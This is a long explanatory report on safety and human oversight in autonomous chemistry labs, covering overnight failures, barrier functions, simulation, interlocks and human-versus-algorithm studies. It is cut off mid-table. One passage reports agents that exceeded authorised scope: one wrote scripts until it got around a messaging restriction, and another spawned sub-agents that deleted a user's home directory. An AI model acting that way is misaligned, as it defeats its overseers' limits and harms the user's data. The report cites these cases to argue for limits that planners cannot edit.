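Too many triggers cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 24 experiments overnight and sets four independent triggers, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per experiment. It would then get at least one false alarm on 62% of nights ($1-0.99^{96}$), and the person on call would soon stop taking them seriously. Many exceptions don't require stopping the whole run, so the software could set aside one sample, continue with the others and leave a message for the morning.

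Some errors set off no trigger. Möller and colleagues cite a catalyst search in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each, while an agent needed about one hour in total. But the agent concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that people found only by inspecting its work. The human team found a catalyst that was more active on average. Someone should therefore read part of the log on a schedule, even if the campaign has raised no exceptions.

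### Pausing a reaction that is already hot

When a planner pauses, it stops sending requests, but the chemicals keep reacting. Ievlev and colleagues offer a graceful stop, which finishes the current step, and an immediate stop, which loses at most the measurement in progress. Either is acceptable for an instrument examining a solid film, but a flask at 130 °C needs a more carefully planned stop.

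Suppose half of the remaining starting material in the coupling reacts every 20 minutes. After the planned 60 minutes, 87.5% has reacted. If an exception leaves the mixture hot for another eight hours, practically all the starting material will react, and the product may begin to decompose. A yield measured in the morning is then the yield after nine hours, and if the software records it as the yield after 60 minutes, the optimiser will learn from false data.

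Heat is the more serious problem. A thin reactor tube cools quickly once the heater is off, but a large flask may generate heat faster than it loses it. If a pump has been adding a reagent slowly, some of that reagent may still be waiting to react when the pump stops. The largest temperature rise it can cause without cooling is roughly

$$\Delta T = f\times\Delta T_{\text{full}}$$

where $f$ is the unreacted share of the full charge and $\Delta T_{\text{full}}$ is the rise if the whole charge reacted at once. With a full rise of 100 °C and 20% unreacted, a mixture at 130 °C could reach 150 °C after the pump had stopped, just below the boiling point of dimethylformamide.

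A procedure therefore needs a definition of "pause" for each of its stages.

| Stage | A reasonable pause | Risk if the software just stops sending commands |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approved, nothing dispensed | Hold the plan | None |
| Reagents mixed but not heated | Seal the vial, cool it if the procedure allows, and record the time | A slow reaction starts, or solvent evaporates |
| Mixture in a heated tube | Flush with solvent, then turn off the heater | The mixture reacts for too long, or solids block the tube |
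| Reagent flowing into a hot flask | Stop the flow but keep stirring and cooling | Reagent builds up and then reacts quickly |
| Measurement under way | Let it finish | Usually none |

The right response also depends on the cause of the exception. Flushing the tube is sensible if the analysis has failed, but pumping more liquid into a blocked tube would raise the pressure further. The chemist should approve these responses together with the campaign limits, so that the software can carry them out overnight without waiting for a person. Restarting should still require a person's consent, as it did with *HERA*.

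Pausing some experiments would spoil them. Ievlev and colleagues give the example of a diffusion study in which the time between measurements is scientifically meaningful. They would let the whole series run and put the checkpoint at the end.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes that laboratories rehearse failures by simulating displaced equipment, slipping grips, stiff caps and lost communication, then compare three responses: stopping safely, trying again and rolling back to an earlier state. Rolling back works for a robot arm's position or a software record, but not for mixed reagents. The paper also proposes reporting the worst outcomes, since an average can hide a rare but severe failure.

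### Who answers at night

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a lack of starting powder halts work at the A-Lab in Berkeley, and that the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

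A student handling one of these faults from home may be able to restart a robot's movement but can't refill a powder. Someone who has just woken up and is looking through a camera is also poorly placed to judge unfamiliar chemistry. It would be reasonable to let that person make the equipment safe, retry a listed action or abandon a sample, but to leave changes to the campaign limits until morning. If nobody answers, the equipment should stay in its safe state while the software contacts someone else.

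A remotely controlled arm would let the person at home do more. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* tested one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with a camera on its wrist and a desktop controller that moves it in six directions. Operators dealt with three staged faults, none of them a spill: a vial transfer that had stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They tended to finish sooner when separate controls handled some of the arm's tilting, although the study had few participants.

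Even with the vial back in its holder, a recovery is useful only if the sample's identity, its freedom from contamination and the later measurements are still acceptable, according to *AI for Science in Space*. The paper also warns against reading too much into one system's 97.5% score on 200 deliberately introduced test cases, because the score measured inspection and reasoning, not physical repair. The University of Toronto describes robotics as a critical bottleneck because brittle handling and unexpected failures still prevent true round-the-clock autonomy.

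How often do these laboratories need a person? The published figures don't quite answer that.

| System | Length of run | Human involvement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Óptima on RoboChem-Flex (Möller and colleagues) | 128 hours, 23 valid experiments | 69 operator turns, or one every 1.9 hours |
| Óptima on RAISE (Möller and colleagues) | 2 hours 38 minutes, 27 evaluations in the main campaigns | 11 operator turns, or one every 14 minutes |
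| Oak Ridge (Ievlev and colleagues) | 8.1 hours, 35 measurements | Less than two hours of attention |
| Toronto (Liu and colleagues) | 20 campaign injections | Longest gap between messages 8 hours 27 minutes |
| A-Lab (Sisson) | Nightly | No rate given |

An operator turn is a message to the agent, which could be an approval, a question or a change of goal. The RAISE campaign had many because the operator had asked to approve the work in small steps. None of these figures is an intervention rate, meaning the number of times per 100 hours that a laboratory stopped because it needed a person. Turn counts also don't measure how long a stop lasted, and the hardware stop on RoboChem-Flex lasted 45 hours. *HERA* measures part of this by counting an agent's waiting time separately from its working time. Laboratories could also report the cause of each stop, how long someone took to answer and whether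 they fixed the problem remotely.

Those numbers would help a laboratory decide whether to keep someone on call. If stops occur at random, on average once every $m$ hours of running, and nobody answers until morning, the expected running time in a night of $T$ hours is

$$m\left(1-e^{-T/m}\right)$$

If a system stops once a day and nobody restarts it, a 16-hour night gives about 11.7 hours of work. A person who could restart it within an hour each time would raise that to about 15.4 hours, enough for five or six more 40-minute experiments, but would be woken on roughly half of all nights. If the system stops once a week, the same person would save about one experiment a night. Lost output alone is then probably not a reason to wake a student, but a leak or a fire still needs an immediate response, however rarely it happens.

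## Safety limits enforced by software and equipment

A reaction can overheat in minutes, which may be before an on-call student can wake up and check the cameras. A laboratory that runs at night therefore needs safety limits that work when nobody is watching. Some are software rules that refuse or change dangerous requests. Others are interlocks, which are devices or programs that block an action unless a safety condition is met, even if the planner requests it.

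### What can go wrong physically

Runaway heating is especially hard to stop. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's rate doubles for every 10 °C of warming, while cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. Suppose a mixture at 60 °C sits in a jacket of water at 20 °C, and the cooling just balances the reaction's heat. If the mixture warms to 70 °C, the cooling increases by 25% but the reaction releases about twice as much heat. The temperature then keeps rising until the starting material runs out or the equipment breaks.

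The same fault is much worse in a larger vessel, because a flask ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much surface area to lose heat through.

One hazard often causes another. Two incompatible reagents can release gas, which raises the pressure in a sealed reactor. A pump pushing against a blocked tube can burst it, and the spilled solvent may reach a hotplate. A robotic arm can also spill solvent by knocking over a bottle, even when the chemistry is correct. According to the *Safe-SDL* framework, errors also spread between software and equipment. A planner's mistake can make equipment move dangerously, and a broken sensor can give the planner false information about the laboratory.

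### A thin accident record

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns of potential accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. Most of the actual incidents researchers have described were minor, such as the spilled samples at Berkeley and the plate that a misaligned robot picked up at Argonne. There seems to be no public register of accidents in self-driving laboratories, and chemists have little reason to mention a small fire in a paper about a new catalyst. The small number of known accidents may therefore be due to poor reporting as much as to good safety.

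A record without accidents is also limited evidence of safety. If one experiment in 100 caused an accident, a laboratory would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 experiments without one ($0.99^{300}$). Three hundred safe runs are thus reasonable evidence that the accident rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. The hundreds of operations that *Safe-SDL* suggests could establish that a robot rarely drops vials, but they are too few to establish the much lower accident rates needed for hazards such as fires.

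A 2007 reactor explosion that killed four people at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Florida, shows how a serious failure can develop. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2009 investigation concluded that the cooling system, which had no backup, had probably failed. As the mixture heated up, sodium in it began to react with the solvent, which released more heat. The company had not recognised this second reaction as a hazard, although it was making its 175th batch. T2's reactor was not part of a self-driving laboratory, but the same combination of a familiar process, a cooling failure and a reaction that nobody had planned for could occur in one.

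### Why a valid command can be unsafe

Software can easily check that a command is written correctly, but a correct command may still be dangerous. "Add 5 ml of dilute acid to flask B" is harmless if the flask holds water, but releases toxic chlorine if it holds bleach. *Safe-SDL* calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that nobody can judge a command's safety from the code alone, because safety depends on factors such as current liquid levels and earlier failures.

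Even a simple transfer involves steps that the command leaves out. *Safe-SDL* divides one into six movements. The pipette moves along one horizontal axis, then the other, then down into the well, and then makes those three movements in reverse. If the software moved the tip sideways before lifting it, the tip would hit the wall of the well.

### The operating domain

*Safe-SDL* starts with an operational design domain, a term from driving automation for the conditions under which a system may operate. It writes the domain as a set of constraints on the laboratory's state $x$, which lists everything relevant to safety, including temperatures, pressures, materials and the positions of the robots:

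$$\mathcal{C}=\{x : c_i(x)\le 0,\; i=1,\dots,m\}$$

Each $c_i$ represents one requirement and is zero or negative when the laboratory meets it. For a flask with a limit of 80 °C, $c_1=T-80$. For a reactor rated to 5 bar, $c_2=P-5$. Rules about which chemicals may mix, where an arm may move and which step must come first can take the same form. The laboratory has to meet every requirement, so a mixture at 60 °C and 6 bar is outside the domain even though its temperature is within the limit.

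These constraints apply to the equipment and its contents, whereas campaign limits restrict what a planner may request. A reaction that heats itself can therefore break a constraint without any request being made.

A flask can be inside the domain but about to leave it. At 79 °C and warming by 10 °C a minute, it will reach the 80 °C limit in six seconds. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a safe set, the states from which the available controls can keep the laboratory inside its domain. A function $h(x)$ measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside.

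### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function limits how quickly that margin may shrink. In the common version that *Safe-SDL* describes, the software sends the command $u^*$ that is closest to the planner's request $u_{\rm AI}$ while satisfying

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the laboratory may approach the edge. If the planner's request satisfies the condition, the software sends it unchanged.

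As an illustration, take a flask with a limit of 80 °C, so that $h=80-T$, and let $\gamma$ be 0.1 per minute. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{dT}{dt}\le 0.1\,(80-T)$$

At 70 °C, the maximum permitted heating rate is 1 °C a minute, so the software lowers a request for 3 °C a minute to that limit.

| Temperature | Fastest permitted heating | Heating after a request for 3 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
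| 20 °C | 6 °C a minute | 3 °C a minute |
| 50 °C | 3 °C a minute | 3 °C a minute |
| 60 °C | 2 °C a minute | 2 °C a minute |
| 70 °C | 1 °C a minute | 1 °C a minute |
| 79 °C | 0.1 °C a minute | 0.1 °C a minute |
| 80 °C | None | None |

Heating the flask from 20 °C to 79 °C takes about 44 minutes under this rule, compared with 20 minutes at the requested rate. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.5 would delay the slowdown until 74 °C and cut the time to about 22 minutes. But a hotplate stays hot after its power drops, so a flask that is still heating quickly near the limit may overshoot it. A simple switch that turned the heater off at 80 °C would have the same problem.

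The rule also changes the experiment, since a flask that takes an extra 24 minutes to warm up may give a different yield. The software should therefore record both the heating the planner requested and the actual heating.

### Where the guarantee fails

The mathematics guarantees that the flask stays at or below 80 °C only if the thermometer is accurate, the model includes every important source of heat, and the equipment can make the necessary correction.

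If the thermometer reads 4 °C low because its tip is not fully in the liquid, the mixture will be at 84 °C when the software reads 80 °C, and the log will look normal.

Now suppose the thermometer is accurate, but the model leaves out the heat of the reaction, which warms the mixture by 0.6 °C a minute. The software stops heating at 80 °C, but the mixture keeps getting warmer. The software increases the cooling as the temperature rises further above the limit, but the cooling balances the heat of the reaction only at 86 °C.

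In the worst case, the reaction releases heat faster than the equipment can remove it. Suppose the mixture is allowed to warm by at most 1 °C a minute at 70 °C. If the reaction alone would warm it by 4 °C a minute, cooling must offset at least 3 °C of that. If cooling can offset only 2 °C, the mixture warms by 2 °C a minute and no command can slow it enough. The reaction speeds up as the mixture warms, so the temperature will pass 80 °C in less than five minutes. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that its method assumes the controls have enough influence over the dangerous variable, which here is temperature.

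A better choice of $h$ would have made the software act sooner. When a pump is feeding a hot flask, the margin should subtract the temperature rise that the unreacted share $f$ can still cause:

$$h=80-(T+f\times\Delta T_{\text{full}})$$

With a full rise of 100 °C and a mixture at 60 °C, the software would now stop the pump before the unreacted share exceeded 20%, even though the mixture was still 20 °C below the limit. This requires knowing $\Delta T_{\text{full}}$. For a new reaction, a chemist can measure it by running a very small sample in a calorimeter, which records how much heat a reaction releases.

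### Simulating a step before running it

*Safe-SDL* puts each physical operation through a transaction, a sequence that must succeed at every stage before the laboratory accepts the result. If the planner asks to warm a flask from 60 °C to 75 °C, the transaction has six stages:

1. Create. The planner submits the request, and the software logs it with the planner's reasons.
2. Read. The software locks the flask and heater so that no other job can use them, then records the sensor readings.
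3. Undergo. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory that the software keeps up to date, carries out the whole change.
4. Test. The software checks the simulated temperatures against the constraints, with an allowance for uncertainty. It would reject a heater setting that reached 82 °C before settling at 75 °C.
5. Do. The command goes to the real heater. If the sensor readings depart too far from the prediction, the software aborts the operation.
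6. Confirm. The software checks that the flask has reached the intended temperature, then releases the lock.

*Safe-SDL* recommends simple models for routine operations and detailed physical simulation for new materials or possible runaway reactions. But a detailed simulation needs data on how fast the reaction goes and how much heat it releases, which chemists often don't have for new chemistry. A digital twin of T2's reactor would have left out the reaction between sodium and solvent unless someone had already identified it.

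The comparison during the fifth stage is more useful for unknown reactions because it works without identifying why a flask is warming too quickly. The software only has to detect that the readings differ from the prediction while there is still time to cool the flask.

Google's VERID, which Delley and colleagues built, simulates each block of commands before a real liquid-handling robot can run it. VERID copies its current record of the equipment and tries the commands on the copy, tracking volumes, pipette tips, container shapes and elapsed time. It can therefore reject commands that would draw air from an empty well, overfill a well or push a pipette into a plate with its lid on.

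In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at the same time. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent then mixed the liquid with seven tips, which left concentrated dye inside them. The dye later washed into the wells, adding about 41% to a 12-microlitre dose. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so it appeared to be the faulty one. VERID's simulation didn't model liquid clinging to a tip. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip left dry.

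Another test was supposed to halve the concentration of dye at each step. The simulation allowed the robot to pipette at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so about 70% of the dye carried over each time instead of 50%. The agent suspected poor mixing, but a person had to watch the video to find the cause. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing method, the dilutions came out almost exactly as planned.

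These tests are good evidence that simulation can prevent collisions and impossible transfers, but they also show that a plan can pass the simulation and still produce bad data. They provide almost no evidence about chemical hazards, since every test used food colouring and water. VERID has rules against dangerous combinations of reagents, but the tests did not check whether those rules work.

### Can a language model recognise the hazard?

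Someone has to write each rule about incompatible chemicals, and nobody can list every dangerous combination. A laboratory could ask a language model to judge combinations the rules don't cover. LabSafety Bench tests this kind of judgement with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a scenario.

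*Safe-SDL* cites models' failures on LabSafety Bench to argue that laboratories need safety mechanisms built into their systems. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better, but the scores are still a good reason not to let a model's approval override a fixed limit. The scores don't measure how well barrier functions or simulations work.

A specialised checker may be more accurate than a general model. Liu and colleagues suggest adding one to the Toronto system, a chemical-safety agent called El Agente Seguro. Before relying on a checker, a laboratory needs to know what share of dangerous plans the checker misses and what share of safe plans it wrongly flags.

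Even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false when dangerous plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checker catches 90% of dangerous plans but also flags 5% of safe ones. In 10,000 plans, it would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and flag about 500 safe ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be real, which makes approval fatigue more likely.

It is safer to use the checker only to stop work. A plan it passes should still have to meet the temperature, pressure and quantity limits. Then, if the checker misses a hazard, the laboratory is no worse off than without it, provided nobody relaxes the other limits because the checker is there.

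### From request forms to hardwired switches

A schema is a machine-readable form that defines a valid request. A schema for heating might require a vessel number, a time and a temperature no higher than 80 °C. In a schema-gated workflow, a chemist and an agent can discuss anything, but only a request that fits the schema can start work. Liu and colleagues describe this as separating conversational planning from authorised execution.

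Permissions determine which kinds of request a program can make. An agent might be allowed to turn on a heater but not to change the maximum temperature. Withholding a permission can block a whole class of action without anyone having to list its dangerous values. A schema is useful for catching a wrong value in a request that is permitted.

A hardwired interlock doesn't depend on the planner's software. For example, an over-temperature cut-out can have its own sensor and a relay that disconnects the heater. The table compares these controls for a hypothetical reactor with a software limit of 80 °C and a separate cut-out at 90 °C.

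| Fault | Schema | Simulation | Barrier function | Separate cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner requests 95 °C | Refuses | Refuses | Holds the mixture at 80 °C | Has nothing to do |
| Flask is empty | Allows heating | Refuses if it tracks volumes | Allows heating | Acts only if its sensor reaches 90 °C |
| Control thermometer reads 15 °C low | Allows heating | Allows heating | Would let the mixture reach 95 °C | Disconnects the heater at 90 °C |
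| Heater is stuck on | Has no effect | Has no effect | Sends a command that the heater ignores | Disconnects the heater at 90 °C |
| Unknown reaction starts at 75 °C | Allows it | Allows it | Works while cooling keeps up | Disconnects the heater, but the reaction continues |
| Reagents are incompatible | Refuses if someone listed the pair | Refuses if someone listed the pair | Allows mixing | Allows mixing |

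The cut-out is the best protection against broken sensors and heaters. It is also the least flexible, because someone may have to adjust its limit in the laboratory with a screwdriver. This manual step helps prevent the planner from changing the limit on its own.

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software in place of the independent hardware protection used in an earlier model, the Therac-20. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), describe six massive overdoses from the Therac-25 between 1985 and 1987. The Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but its hardware protection kept the fault from harming patients.

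Hardware can fail too. A cut-out sensor may come loose, and a relief valve may be too small for the gas that a runaway reaction produces. Laboratories should test these devices on a schedule, because a broken interlock can go unnoticed for years if nothing else goes wrong.

### Why limits must sit outside the planner

A limit gives little protection if the planner can edit it. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded their authorised scope. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that write software, includes two such accounts. In one, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In the other, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

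These are participants' recollections, and none of the agents was running a reactor. But both failures could occur in a laboratory if an agent trying to finish a campaign treated a temperature limit as an obstacle, or if an instruction about temperature dropped out of its working memory during a long run. The study recommends enforcing high-risk limits below the prompt, in a part of the system that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

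A planner that optimises only for yield will move towards any conditions that give more product, including dangerous ones that nobody ruled out. If the safety limits are stored in a file that the planner's account can write to, even an ordinary programming mistake could change them.

*Safe-SDL* divides the work among three levels. At the top, a planner proposes experiments. In the middle, a safety kernel checks the constraints, runs simulations and decides whether an operation may proceed. At the bottom, barrier functions run on dedicated hardware next to the equipment. The kernel is small enough for engineers to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that it follows its specification. This doesn't establish that the limits in the specification, such as 80 °C, are the right ones.

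A safety check should also use information from outside the planner. A rule against mixing acid with bleach won't help if the planner has recorded the bleach as water and the software accepts that record. Scanning a barcode on the bottle is more reliable, although the bottle could still contain the wrong liquid.

*Safe-SDL* claims that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting through several independent layers of protection. This is true only if the layers are independent. If each of three layers independently missed 10% of faults, only one fault in 1,000 would get past all three. But a simulation, a constraint check and a barrier function that all use the same thermometer can all fail if that thermometer is wrong. A laboratory should trace where each layer gets its data before counting it as a separate safeguard.

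### Can these limits replace sign-off?

There is a good case for replacing sign-off with software limits in fast, repetitive work. Software can check a temperature limit in a fraction of a second and apply it as strictly on the ten-thousandth run as on the first, which a chemist can't do. Barrier functions can also correct a fault while the reaction is running, after the chemist has signed the plan.

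The objection is that limits block only the hazards someone has encoded. A chemist may notice that a proposed solvent reacts with a new reagent, even if no rule mentions either of them. Limits can also become outdated when someone replaces a reactor. They can interact with the planner in unexpected ways, as when VERID's refusal led the agent to use seven tips.

How much human sign-off adds to these limits depends on how often chemists would catch the hazards that the limits miss. Chemists may miss them too, as they missed the incompatible ingredients in Google and Molecule.one's project. Suppose that limits stop 95 of every 100 dangerous plans and that a chemist would catch 30% of the other five. Reviewing every plan would then prevent one or two more dangerous experiments. Without the limits, a chemist who caught half of all dangerous plans would prevent 50. Good limits therefore make routine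 sign-off much less valuable, but the few dangerous plans that get through may include the worst ones, because the hazards that nobody encoded are often the unfamiliar ones.

A cap on the amount of material reduces the harm from an accident even if nobody knows what could cause it. If a compound unexpectedly decomposes and releases 2,000 joules per gram, five milligrams would release 10 joules, enough to warm a teaspoon of water by about half a degree Celsius. Half a kilogram would release a million joules, enough to bring three litres of water from room temperature to the boil. The cap gives less protection against substances that are highly toxic in milligram amounts.

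Safety limits also have to cover waste. A laboratory might run thousands of tiny reactions, each safe on its own, and send all the leftovers to one bottle, where an oxidant from one campaign could mix with a flammable solvent from another. Checking each experiment separately would miss this hazard, so the software should treat the waste bottle as another reaction vessel and apply the same rules about what may go into it.

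For small reactions with familiar reagents, a laboratory could reasonably rely on enforced limits instead of having a person approve every plan. A qualified person should still approve new reagents, larger amounts and changes to the limits. For example, before the coupling campaign ran reactions at 170 °C, a chemist would need to check for decomposition as well as pressure.

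## How human judgement affects the quality of results

Chemists step in to prevent harm, as when they check for decomposition before a run at 170 °C, but also to improve the results. Whether they improve results needs separate evidence, because a reviewer can prevent an accident just by recognising a bad experiment and refusing it, but can improve a search only by choosing a better experiment than the software would have. A laboratory might therefore want a person to approve new reagents but let the optimiser choose the next experiment.

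There is a good case for running the experimental loop without human intervention. An optimiser is fast, consistent and free of personal attachment to a hypothesis. A chemist whose early idea worked may keep testing small variations on it, or explain away results that contradict it.

The argument for human intervention is that people can supply what the software lacks. An optimiser can't detect a poorly chosen objective or a shifted backlight, and it can use only the chemistry in its data. King thinks human scientists are still better at "tacit experimental understanding" and at identifying questions that are important as well as tractable. The arguments for and against intervention are both plausible, so experiments that compared people with algorithms are useful evidence.

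### Growing crystals with and without chemists

A group at the University of Glasgow ran two controlled comparisons using polyoxometalates, large clusters of metal and oxygen atoms that crystallise only from certain mixtures. The group wanted to learn which mixtures work so that a model could predict the results of untried ones. In the 2017 study, a model reached 82.4% accuracy when an algorithm chose the experiments, 77.1% when PhD students chose them and 68.1% when they were chosen at random. Chemistry World's *Humans come out second best against efficient robot chemist* suggested that such algorithms could help chemists address their own blind spots and biases.

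In *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019) tested whether chemists and the algorithm would do better together. Their target was a wheel-shaped cluster containing 120 molybdenum and six cerium atoms. Every method started from the same data and ran 100 experiments in ten rounds. In the mixed teams, the algorithm proposed 20 experiments per round and a chemist picked ten. The researchers scored each method's predictions on 989 experiments.

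| Who chose the experiments | Runs | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists alone | 2 | 66.3 ± 1.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 2 | 71.8 ± 0.3% |
| Chemist and algorithm together | 3 | 75.6 ± 1.8% |

The starting data already gave the model 66.5% accuracy, so the chemists working alone did not improve it. The teams predicted about 38 more of the 989 experiments correctly than the algorithm did, a lead of 3.8 percentage points. They also mapped a crystal-forming region about 36% larger.

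The chemists based their picks on knowledge that wasn't available to the algorithm. Too little acid stops the chemical reduction that the cluster needs, too much reducing agent carries that reduction too far, and too little molybdenum prevents the wheel from forming. But this knowledge did not help the chemists when they worked alone. One explored about as widely as the algorithm, while the other stayed so close to known crystals that the result resembled a random search. In a team, the algorithm wrote the list the chemist picked from, which limited how cautious the chemist could be.

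With two or three runs per method, luck or the choice of participants could explain part of the difference. The study also had no runs in which software picked ten experiments at random from the algorithm's 20. If the algorithm's ten top-ranked experiments were very similar to each other, any other way of picking from the 20 might have widened the search. The result is encouraging for mixed teams, but it doesn't establish that chemical knowledge caused the improvement.

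The crystals also had to grow overnight, so a chemist could choose the next ten experiments without delaying the robot much. Waiting for a chemist to choose would slow a loop of 40-minute reactions far more.

More recently, people got better results than language-model agents in the RoboChem-Flex comparison and, on average, in the catalyst search that Möller and colleagues cite. However, the people directing the RoboChem-Flex campaign also used an optimiser, so their results did not come from human judgement alone.

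Single successes by teams of chemists and AI models are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe Chemma, a language model trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. Chemists used it to develop a new coupling between two carbon fragments. They found a suitable solvent and catalyst component within 15 experiments, and the reaction had an isolated yield of 67%. The result is useful, but it doesn't show how much the chemists contributed.

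### Polybot's adviser

A chemist who watches every result gives up much of the time that automation saves, so it would help to know when to look. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents software that advises researchers on this as they run Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. Polybot coats surfaces with a polymer, turns the films into transistors and measures how well they conduct both ions and electrons. It can vary the solution's concentration, the coating temperature and speed, and the width of tiny grooves in the surface.

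After each new result, the adviser checks several indicators for signs that progress has stalled, retrains a set of prediction models to see which works best, and estimates which settings matter most. If performance declines, it prompts the researchers to consider a new strategy or a different search space, according to the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*. The researchers don't have to respond, so the prompt is not an approval gate, and they can make changes at other times too.

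Polybot began with 21 conditions spread across the search space. A Gaussian process then guided 12 more experiments before progress stalled. The adviser found that a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, now fitted the data best. The researchers switched to it and narrowed the search space. About 20 experiments later, Polybot made a film that scored 1,275 on a measure combining how easily charge moves through the film and how much charge the film can store.

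This film's reported 150% improvement is relative to spin-coated films, which researchers make by spreading liquid over a rapidly spinning surface. The study also gives two other comparisons. The earlier scores in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Compared with | Improvement | Approximate earlier score | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-coated films | 150% | 510 | The coating method and everything below |
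| Best of the 21 starting conditions | 50% | 850 | An optimiser chose experiments, then people intervened |
| Best film before the intervention | About 30% | 980 | The model, the search space and about 20 more experiments |

The best starting condition gave nearly half of the gain over spin-coating before the optimiser had chosen anything. The 30% figure is a better measure of the intervention's effect, although some of that gain might have come from running more experiments.

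Dai and colleagues also tried continuing with the Gaussian process, and performance kept falling. But they ran this comparison after narrowing the search space, so it tests only the change of model. Software could have made that change, since the adviser had already identified the better model. The researchers' own contribution was deciding how to narrow the space, and they did no comparison run in the original space. The study is good evidence that it helps to change strategy partway through a campaign, but weak evidence that a person has to make the change.

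A stall is also a poor reason to intervene if there is no other evidence of a problem. If a laboratory chose its experiments at random, the chance that none of the next $k$ results would beat the best of the first $n$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

If conditions were chosen at random, ten experiments following the first 33 would fail to improve on the best result 77% of the time. A good optimiser should improve more often, but it also tests some uncertain conditions, many of which give poor results. The adviser's comparison of models gives researchers a stronger reason to change strategy than ten experiments without improvement.

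### Giving the optimiser a chemist's opinion

Chemists can also influence the search directly. *New system combines human, artificial intelligence to improve experimentation*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), describes software at the lab that shows researchers early observations and lets them vote on what they want to see more of. Another ORNL design lets an operator adjust an agent's strategy and objectives during experiments. Both are more flexible than yes-or-no approval, but a person who is confident and mistaken could send the search in the wrong direction.

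Carl Hvarfner and colleagues proposed a way to limit that damage in *πBO* (2022). The user gives each condition $x$ a weight $\pi(x)$ according to how promising it looks. The optimiser multiplies its usual score by that weight, whose influence fades as the experiments accumulate. With expected improvement as the usual score, the new score at experiment $n$ is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)\times\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

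where $\beta$ represents the user's confidence. In the first round of the earlier invented example, an untried photocatalyst had an expected improvement of 3.9, and a small change to the best run had 3.2. Suppose a chemist thinks the untried photocatalyst is half as promising, giving it a weight of 0.5 and the small change a weight of 1. With $\beta=10$, the photocatalyst's score at the tenth experiment falls to 1.95, so the optimiser tries the small change. If the two expected improvements stayed the same, the photocatalyst would move back into the lead at about the 36th experiment.

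In that example, the untried photocatalyst turned out to be the better choice. The chemist's doubt would have delayed the discovery, whereas removing the photocatalyst from the search space would have prevented it. Hvarfner and colleagues tested their method on computing problems, so its value in chemistry still needs testing. Even so, laboratories should give an optimiser scientific hunches as weights that fade and safety limits as fixed rules.

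### A-Lab's missing new materials

The most serious dispute about unsupervised results concerns their interpretation. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented the results of A-Lab, the Berkeley powder laboratory. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) summarised the claim as 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, or 43 with human help, but concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

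A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, they scatter most strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, as the corrected paper is now called, describes the analysis. One program suggested which compounds were present. Another adjusted a model of those compounds until the calculated pattern came close to the measured one. The researchers trained the second program to reduce an error score, usually defined as

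$$R_{\rm wp}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\left(y_i^{\rm measured}-y_i^{\rm calculated}\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i\left(y_i^{\rm measured}\right)^2}}$$

where $y_i$ is the X-ray intensity at angle $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight given to that measurement. A low score means that the proposed compounds fit the pattern. It doesn't rule out a different compound that fits just as well, and the program had no reward for looking for one. The researchers trained it on eight patterns from a single compound and checked it on three mixtures of two others, a narrow preparation for 58 unfamiliar targets.

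Most of the mistakes Leeman and colleagues identified involved disorder. A-Lab's targets came from a database of computed structures in which each element has its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar metals often share the same positions at random. Many of the "new" targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. Five were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants date back to ancient Egypt.

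Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the paper classed as full successes, and more than one in some of them.

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the metals were ordered as predicted | 24 |
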